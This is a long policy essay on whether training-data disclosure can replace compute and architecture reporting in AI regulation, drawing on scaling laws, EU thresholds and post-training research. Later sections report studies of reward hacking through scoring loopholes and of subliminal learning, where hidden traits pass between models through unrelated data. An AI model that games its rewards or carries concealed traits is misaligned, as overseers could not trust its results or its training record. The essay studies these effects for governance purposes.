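Models that share mistakes can still be easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 91.4% when another model paraphrased the responses, 88.9% when their words were shuffled, and 58.1% when they were reduced to one-paragraph summaries. The last figure is still well above chance, so the content also differed somewhat.

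A classifier's ability to tell chatbots apart doesn't contradict the studies of shared errors. The classifier needs only a few consistent habits, such as ChatGPT's frequent use of "certainly", and two chatbots can give the same wrong date in different words. Post-training may even make models easier to tell apart while making their answers more alike. Among four open models, the classifier was right 87.3% of the time for the base versions and 96.3% for the instruction-tuned ones (though the prompts differed), while Goel and colleagues found that tuned models gave more similar answers to multiple-choice questions. A regulator who asks whether two models "behave alike" therefore has to say in what respect.

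Style also varies when much of the training is shared. Given a text written by one of four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier identified the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. According to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier can distinguish even models trained on the same dataset with better-than-chance accuracy, and the order of the data has a relatively strong influence. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes these differences to randomness in training.

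### Why these studies can't isolate data

Researchers could attribute the similarity to training data only if they knew how much data each pair of models shares and had pairs that share data but little else. They have neither for commercial models. The leading ones are mostly transformers, trained on large web collections and then tuned with human feedback. Because architecture, data and tuning vary so little, researchers can't determine statistically which one makes the models alike. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, and leaves separating them to future work.

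Rising accuracy could also make models look alike, whatever their training data. As models improve, they make fewer careless errors, and the questions they still miss are more likely to have one very plausible wrong option. Some of the missed questions will have a wrong answer key, so two models that both choose the correct option will appear to share a mistake.

Even proof that shared data caused the similarity would not show whether data disclosure can replace architecture or compute reporting. A regulator needs to know whether information about architecture or compute improves a prediction once the data are known, and can't learn that by comparing models whose data are secret. If models trained on very different datasets turned out to be similar, the case for data disclosure would be weaker, because a regulator could learn little from the datasets about how the models differed.

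### Copying as a rival explanation

A model may also resemble another because its developer trained it on the other's outputs, a practice called distillation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of this in 18 models from eight companies. The models handled simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using software tools to look up and change records. Some steps are necessary to finish a task, so agreement on them is weak evidence of distillation. The team therefore focused on optional tools, which some successful models used and others didn't.

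The reference model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons before it answers. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the same choice about optional tools 82.6% of the time when also in thinking mode. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer as the reference model, did so 81.0% of the time. Kimi was also slightly closer than Opus to the reference model in how it reused the results of earlier steps (94.7% against 93.7%). In one task, Kimi and Claude both began by looking up the customer's email address, while GPT-5 began with the name and postcode.

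The resemblance has limits. Opus was still marginally closer than Kimi to the reference model on the overall measure of tool use (83.0% against 82.7%), and its wording was closer too. When both models in a pair completed a task, Kimi and Claude agreed on optional tools far more often than GPT-5 and Claude did (0.66 against 0.20), but when both failed, Kimi was slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Claude.

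To test whether copying could produce such a pattern, the team fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude at work. The similarity of its tool use to Claude's rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1's fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The experiment makes distillation a credible explanation for Kimi's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude. If Moonshot did, the relevant training data would be Claude's outputs, which a list of websites would leave out.

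### Similar representations

Some researchers look for convergence in models' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world behind the data, even if one model learns from text and another from images. In one supporting experiment, Huh gave images from Wikipedia to five vision models and the images' captions to 11 language models. More powerful models had more similar representations.

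If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the case for data disclosure, since the choice of dataset would matter less as models improved. But the evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. One common method finds the k pictures a vision model places closest to a given picture and the k captions a language model places closest to that picture's caption, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Other methods compare the overall layout of the two models' representations.

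Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many of these scores rise with the size of the network even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score expected by chance, especially for the overall-layout methods. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (100 for two 10-layer networks, 2,500 for two 50-layer networks), and researchers often report only the best match. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the scores produced by chance, then corrected for them. The convergence in overall layout largely disappeared, but significant agreement on close neighbours remained.

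That agreement also depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested models on collections of up to 15 million captioned images. Each model's best match improved as the collection grew, but the two models' matches were often no longer the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap stays stable if k grows in proportion to the collection, so the models seem to agree on broad neighbourhoods more than on exact matches. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues, however, that tests using one caption per picture underestimate the similarity because a single caption omits so much. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models when the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

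Models with similar representations can still behave differently, because their later layers can turn those representations into different outputs. Two chatbots might both place a request for a bomb recipe close to other questions about explosives, yet one could refuse it and the other answer. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models they compared placed the same inputs near each other but at different distances, and a small difference in distance can be enough to change whether a model answers a request or refuses it.

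## Checking what a compute report adds

Two models can learn from exactly the same text and still differ greatly in ability, because one of them is larger. Researchers estimate such differences with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 transformers and then a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-examined their formula, which gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

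L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict the next word of ordinary text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data.

### The same data at two sizes

Suppose two developers train on the same 1.5 trillion tokens, one with a model of 1 billion parameters and the other with a model of 70 billion. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28), the losses are

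1 billion parameters: 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.16 = 2.20

70 billion parameters: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

Only the middle number changes, and it depends on model size. By the 6ND formula, training takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP for the small model and 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the large one, a 70-fold difference.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that these constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots on a published graph and refitted the formula. The original paper's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort the predictions. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

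| Constants | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 70 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 0.27 |
| 2022, before rounding | 2.19 | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 0.28 |

The correction raises both losses but hardly changes the gap. A gap of 0.28 means that the large model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.9%, against 10.6% for the small one. These differences multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the large model gives the whole passage about a trillion times the probability that the small one does. More text of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because even with unlimited tokens the small model's loss would be about 2.17 (1.82 + 0.36, before rounding), still well above the large model's 1.97.

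These figures are extrapolations, because the original runs used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The constants would also change with a different dataset or architecture. But the general pattern is well supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive the original results were to changes in the method and confirmed the main practical advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data.

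If every developer followed that advice, a regulator would have almost no need for compute reports. With the corrected constants, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. A regulator who learned that a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens could then infer that it had 500 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Developers often train small models on far more data than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Under that rule, the European Commission's two example models trained on 36 trillion tokens would each have 1.8 trillion parameters. They have 600 million and 1.7 billion, so the estimates would be too high by factors of 3,000 and about 1,000. The best ratio also seems to depend on data quality, according to work that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

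### Compute and the loss-to-loss curve

The scaling law supplies what was missing from the loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If g is the curve that links text loss to test loss, combining the two gives

L_test ≈ g(L(N, D))

The choice of data largely fixes g, while the number of parameters and tokens determines how far along the curve a model gets. Models further along typically used more compute. A regulator with a full data disclosure would know the dataset and the number of tokens but not the number of parameters, N. In the example above, the text loss could then be anywhere from 1.97 to 2.25 for models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

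The team also needed compute figures to draw the curves, because it estimated the constants E_text and E_test from separate fits of loss against compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the two kinds of scaling law as complementary. Together, the laws predict how well a model with a given compute budget will do on a test.

### One dataset on both sides of the legal line

Data disclosure also can't settle whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All the models in this table use the same dataset of 10 trillion tokens:

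| Model | Passes through the data | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 40 billion active per token | 1 | 2.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion parameters | 1 | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion parameters | 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400 billion parameters | 1 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Disclosing the number of passes over the training data would distinguish the two 100-billion-parameter models, but not the 8-billion-parameter model from the largest one.

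The compute figure has a weakness too. The mixture-of-experts model in the second row was trained with less than half the compute of the 100-billion-parameter model's single pass, but it might still be the better model. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of AI progress, notes that mixture-of-experts designs make it possible to train a better model with less compute. A regulator would need the architecture report to know when to expect this.

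### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. They defend compute as an initial filter because the alternatives are harder to use. Their preliminary ratings, which assume in each row that everything else stays fixed, include:

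| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |

The first row somewhat supports the view that architecture matters little. But the ratings don't support replacing compute reporting with data disclosure. Nobody has a standard measure of data quality, so a rule with a quality threshold would be hard to write. An early compute estimate also gives a regulator time to ask for precautions such as better protection against theft.

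Compute also has the advantage of tracking the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most small companies and universities, at least until computing gets cheaper.

After this first filter, Heim and Koessler would use tests of the models to decide which safety measures to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and calls compute, capability and risk thresholds "not substitutes for each other". If even a capability test can't replace the filter, because it comes too late, a description of the training data is unlikely to.

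### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Governments have never justified their choice of 10^25 or 10^26. A threshold also ignores anything a developer does to make a model safer, so it would treat two models that used the same compute alike even if only one had safety training.

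A detailed data disclosure could help with the last problem, since the examples used in safety training are training data. The regulator would still have to test whether the safety training worked.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats the argument and calls the trend systematic.

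However, comparing parameter counts can exaggerate the difference in compute. Gupta and colleagues list third-party estimates of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The Llama estimate implies about 15 trillion training tokens. If Meta used as many for the 8-billion-parameter version, training that model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon would then have 22 times as many parameters as the smaller Llama but have used only about five times as much compute, because Llama was trained on roughly four times as much text.

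A fivefold difference is still a problem for anyone who treats compute as a precise measure of ability. Disclosing token counts and data quality as well would help explain the difference. But the example is no reason to drop the compute figure, which is a better guide to these two models than their size.

Defenders of thresholds also point out that small models usually overtake older large models, not the leading models of their own time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear there first. This is a good reason to watch the largest models, but it is less reassuring about what happens a year or two later, when models below the threshold have the same abilities.

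### Falling compute requirements

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the requirement halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses at a fourfold improvement each year, or halving every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year, or halving every 7½ months, but they based this on the falling price of using models, so their figure doesn't measure training directly.

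If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 6 to 8 months, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.6 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026. A reporting threshold that stayed at 10^25 FLOP would miss most new models with that ability.

Lowering the threshold would catch them, but Heim and Koessler note that it would also cover many smaller developers. The number of covered models is already growing under the current threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator with few staff might therefore want to raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. A lower threshold may also be unnecessary if society becomes better at coping with a given ability.

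Whether data disclosure could make up for these efficiency gains depends on where they come from. Hooker attributes some of them to better data, for example from removing duplicates and poor examples. A developer who described this work would give the regulator a reason to look at a model below the threshold. Other gains come from architecture and training methods. Olmo Hybrid needed fewer training tokens mainly because of its different layers, which a list of datasets would not have revealed. Faster progress in efficiency therefore makes architecture reports more useful.

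### Reusing earlier models

Developers can also save compute by building on existing models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get advanced capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute for pre-training, and that distillation may keep a developer below the threshold.

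Of the weaknesses in compute reporting, distillation is the one data disclosure can best address. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, so a small model that learned from a very capable one may look unremarkable. Naming the parent in a disclosure would reveal the connection, but the regulator would still want test results or a compute figure for the parent to judge how much the small model might have learned.

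### Compute for reinforcement learning

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They expected that later stages of training would not let a model overtake others pre-trained with many times more compute.

That advice is now out of date. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes an accompanying chart in which accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. If developers now scale up reinforcement learning, leaving it out could hide a large part of the total compute, so the EU's decision to count it looks sound.

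A description of the training data would be a poor guide to the amount of compute, because it would list the same problems however many times the model attempted them. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics problems, and each attempt at a solution runs to 10,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it about 6, so each token takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. The total is 8 × 10^22 FLOP with 100 attempts per problem and 8 × 10^24 with 10,000. Adding the 6 × 10^24 FLOP for one pre-training pass in the table above puts the model over the EU threshold only in the second case.

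Some people have doubted that reinforcement learning adds much ability, however much compute it uses. *Slowdown After 2028* discusses experiments in which the original model, given enough attempts at each problem, solved as many problems as the version trained further with reinforcement learning. That would mean the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Whether an ability is new or only more reliable may not matter much to a regulator, because a model that reliably gives a dangerous answer is a greater concern than one that gives it once in 400 attempts.

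### Compute at the time of use

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Training compute doesn't include this inference compute. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order on AI and the UK's emerging code of practice tie no obligations to inference.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Multiplying inference compute by ten is worth roughly 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute:

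effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten of inference

By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ansari suggests that a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. Under the same rule, that would take about 700 times the usual inference compute.

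The rule is only rough. Extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and when the task would take people a long time. Ord noted in early 2025 that with many techniques, adding compute stopped helping after a certain point. But these limits were rising quickly. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought the company's research assistant based on o3 might well outperform a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP.

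Neither a data disclosure nor a training compute report shows how much inference compute someone will use. The same model might answer one customer's question in a second and work on another's for a day. Data disclosure can still reveal whether the developer trained the model to reason at length. Ord considers a two-part threshold that would use this information. It would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord warns that this would be more complex and have fewer clear lines.

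Ansari would keep training thresholds as an early screen and add controls on deployed models. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. That count covers only the technology, and several of the methods would be easier to evade than a reader might infer from it. None of the methods was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

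### Proposals to revise or replace the thresholds

The AI Act requires the European Commission to update its compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had been put aside. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

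A threshold could move automatically. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and Heim and Koessler mention setting it at one tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If that model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both versions depend on good compute reports, and to find a percentile, a regulator would also need figures from developers whose models fall below the threshold.

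Another option is to combine several measures. Hooker recommends a risk index instead of compute alone. The EU already allows something similar when the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Heim and Koessler list the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and quantity of the data, training compute, capabilities and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Data disclosure would inform one part of this judgement.

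A regulator could also attach duties to companies. California's SB 53 does this in part, since only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. A company-based trigger avoids arguments over how to count the compute for each model, and it would still apply if the company found a more efficient way to train. But it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Data disclosure wouldn't help regulators apply such a trigger, but it might help them find the small company.

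Proposals for international agreements differ on where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The limit above which they would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One proposal, by Scher and colleagues, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so that developers couldn't greatly improve an existing model without attracting attention.

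*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises governments for defining advanced AI by inputs, such as compute and chip performance, instead of by observed effects in real settings. This more basic objection also applies to training data, which are another input, so it supports testing models rather than replacing compute reports with data disclosure.

The case for giving data a larger role is strongest in biology. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools, which generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a regulator needed to know both the data and the compute to apply it. Hooker points out that a developer could keep biological data just below half of the total,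 so that the model was subject only to the general threshold of 10^26, a thousand times higher. This would be easier to spot if developers disclosed the amount of biological data as well as its share.

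## Accounting for post-training and model-generated data

A pre-training corpus is fixed before training begins, so its text does not depend on the output of the model being trained. Betker's claim and most of the relevant experiments concern this kind of data. In the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, however, a model generates its own training examples, and in other stages it may learn from text that another model wrote, selected or scored. Two developers who start with the same list of problems can therefore train on different data.

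### How reinforcement learning makes its data

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several attempts at each prompt, often eight or sixteen. A program or a second model then gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

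The parameter update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The updated model then generates new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves the problem half the time will almost always produce at least one correct attempt in a group of eight, but one that solves it 2% of the time will do so in only about 15% of groups (1 − 0.98^8). Whether the weaker model learns from the problem early in training is therefore largely luck.

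The reward also shapes the data, since a different scoring rule would reinforce different attempts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that when an AI judge has several flaws, the one a model exploits first depends on both how often the starting model produces that kind of answer and how often the judge rewards it.

Even a record of every attempt and reward used in training would not be enough to predict the outcome, because the effect of the data can depend on the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model learned from the same stored attempts with the same randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 paired runs of 500 updates, one checkpoint improved more on average than the other, and its results varied more.

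### How far repeated runs diverge

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest collection of repeated runs, in which small Qwen models were trained on programming problems 325 times. Loopholes in the scoring allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. For each run, the paper records the onset, the first update at which at least half the attempts were hacks.

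They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of eight recipes, then compared the median onset of five runs with that of the other five. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average, although the model, problems, rewards and settings were the same. The order of the problems had a larger effect. Four orderings that the team designed with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four simpler orderings. All eight orderings used the same problems, so a list of the problems would not distinguish them.

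Some of this variation is predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a smaller model, and it predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%. But it needed as inputs the order of the problems, the number of attempts, the learning rate (the optimiser's step size) and how often the starting model solved or hacked each problem. A data disclosure that allowed the same prediction would have to include much of the information in a model report.

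Other behaviour can vary even more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and scores varied more between runs than between the two rewards being studied. A single run can therefore mislead, but three runs per reward are too few to show how often the sign changes.

Political preferences seem steadier. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five kinds of post-training on three models, using three seeds for each and the same examples. Agreement with Democratic positions typically varied by 0.012 to 0.076 between seeds, depending on the model and method, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

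Average skill is also fairly stable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), three independent runs were approaching performance levels within about 0.02 of each other. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that programming scores for 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across three seeds, and that the kinds of failure were also stable.

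Some apparent differences between training runs are measurement noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by how hard they were for a trained model, using 32 attempts at each. The sets of problems overlapped by 0.751 between models trained with different seeds, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two tests of the same model overlapped by 0.798, so about four fifths of the disagreement would have appeared without any retraining.

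In reinforcement learning, as in ordinary training, scores were more stable than individual behaviours. The variation in behaviour limits what any description of training can predict, and it is a reason to test the finished model.

### Subliminal learning

Model-generated data create a further problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

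In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This "teacher" then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the teacher's far more often than it did before the fine-tuning. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

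In a later replication of subliminal learning, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. One student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time. Another, trained on the same sequences by a different method, did so 3% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had different ones. Their theoretical argument explains why a shared starting point should help. In simplified form, suppose both models start with parameters θ₀, and training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where the small change Δ includes the trait. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. The student now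 takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

step = η × JᵀJΔ

Here η is the learning rate. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η × |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar result for a single training step.

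A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. It outputs the number a + 0.5b, and b alone sets its preference for owls. The teacher's b is 1 higher than the student's, so its output is 0.5 higher. To narrow this gap, the training step raises the student's a by 0.5η and its b by 0.25η, which strengthens the preference for owls even though the student was trained only on numbers. If a different model's output were a − 0.5b, training it on the same gap would lower b and weaken the preference.

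The argument covers one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, not thousands of steps on sampled text. It also doesn't directly cover the standard experiment, in which an instruction produces the trait and the teacher and student have the same parameters, so Δ is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps to fill that gap. It shows that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

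This would also explain why the effect depends on the model, since different models represent the same concept with different numbers. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the number sequences that Qwen had written with that trait.

### The dispute over when it happens

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. Most experiments with open models used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The rank of those matrices limits how many independent directions the update can take. In the paper's tests, transfer was weak at low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones and weak again at high ones, and it disappeared when all the parameters were fine-tuned.

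It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They trained one Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's default prompt, it did so in 0.9%, compared with 8.9% before this training. A regulator who tested the student only under the default prompt would have missed the trait.

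Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in trait transfer as rank increased, but traced it to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased. With 500,000 different examples, even full fine-tuning transferred the trait strongly. Repetition did not make up for a small dataset, as high-rank students showed less of the trait after 40 passes through 10,000 examples than after two passes through 25,800.

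This disproves the claim that the effect needs LoRA, but the effect may still be fragile. For each rank, the team reported the learning rate with the strongest transfer, so the main results show what is possible, not what a typical developer should expect. Blank and colleagues had also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Feng and colleagues obtained it with plain SGD given enough varied data, as have other researchers. It matters more to a regulator that the same dataset can be harmless under one training method and pass on a strong bias under another.

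The need for a shared base model also turns out to be a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how large the increase was among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
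|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 million and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows compare Pythia transformers with the same architecture, size and pre-training corpus. A regulator who knew all of that and had read every number in the fine-tuning data still could not have told a pair with strong transfer from one with almost none without knowing whether the two models had the same starting parameters.

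Tang and colleagues found that this information can be wrong even in careful public releases. Some published Pythia variants that were meant to have different starting parameters shared them, so the team had to train new ones. Their results come mainly from very small models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

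Skills can pass between models, as preferences can. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers improved the letter counting of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron student, which had a different base model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Knowing the teacher's trait doesn't tell a regulator exactly what the student will acquire. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, then measured how each student's probability for every possible answer changed:

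gain = average of ln(probability after training / probability before)

If "emerald" rises from 1% to 2%, its gain is 0.69. If "green" rises from 5% to 15%, its gain is 1.10, so green gains more even though the teacher preferred emerald. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases (75.3%). In 508 of those, that answer belonged to the same group as the trait, such as similar hues.

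The pattern of gains between groups was moderately similar across five open models, so a regulator might be able to predict the general direction of a bias. But each teacher shared a base model with its student, so the study provides no evidence about pairs with different base models.

### Teachers that select or score

One model can influence another without writing any of its training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the teacher's favorite animal, yet a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the same base model as the student did.

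The main reason seems to be that the teacher could give the word "bear" a high probability even though it never appeared in the text. In a related experiment, the team left animal names out of the comparison, and the effect fell sharply. A description of the text would not reveal this channel, but a record of the teacher's probabilities might.

Selecting data can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which a biased model chooses examples from an existing dataset, such as answers on the Stack Exchange forums, and a student model is trained on them. The student can acquire the bias even though the biased model wrote none of the examples. A developer could truthfully list the source as Stack Exchange without disclosing that a model had selected the examples.

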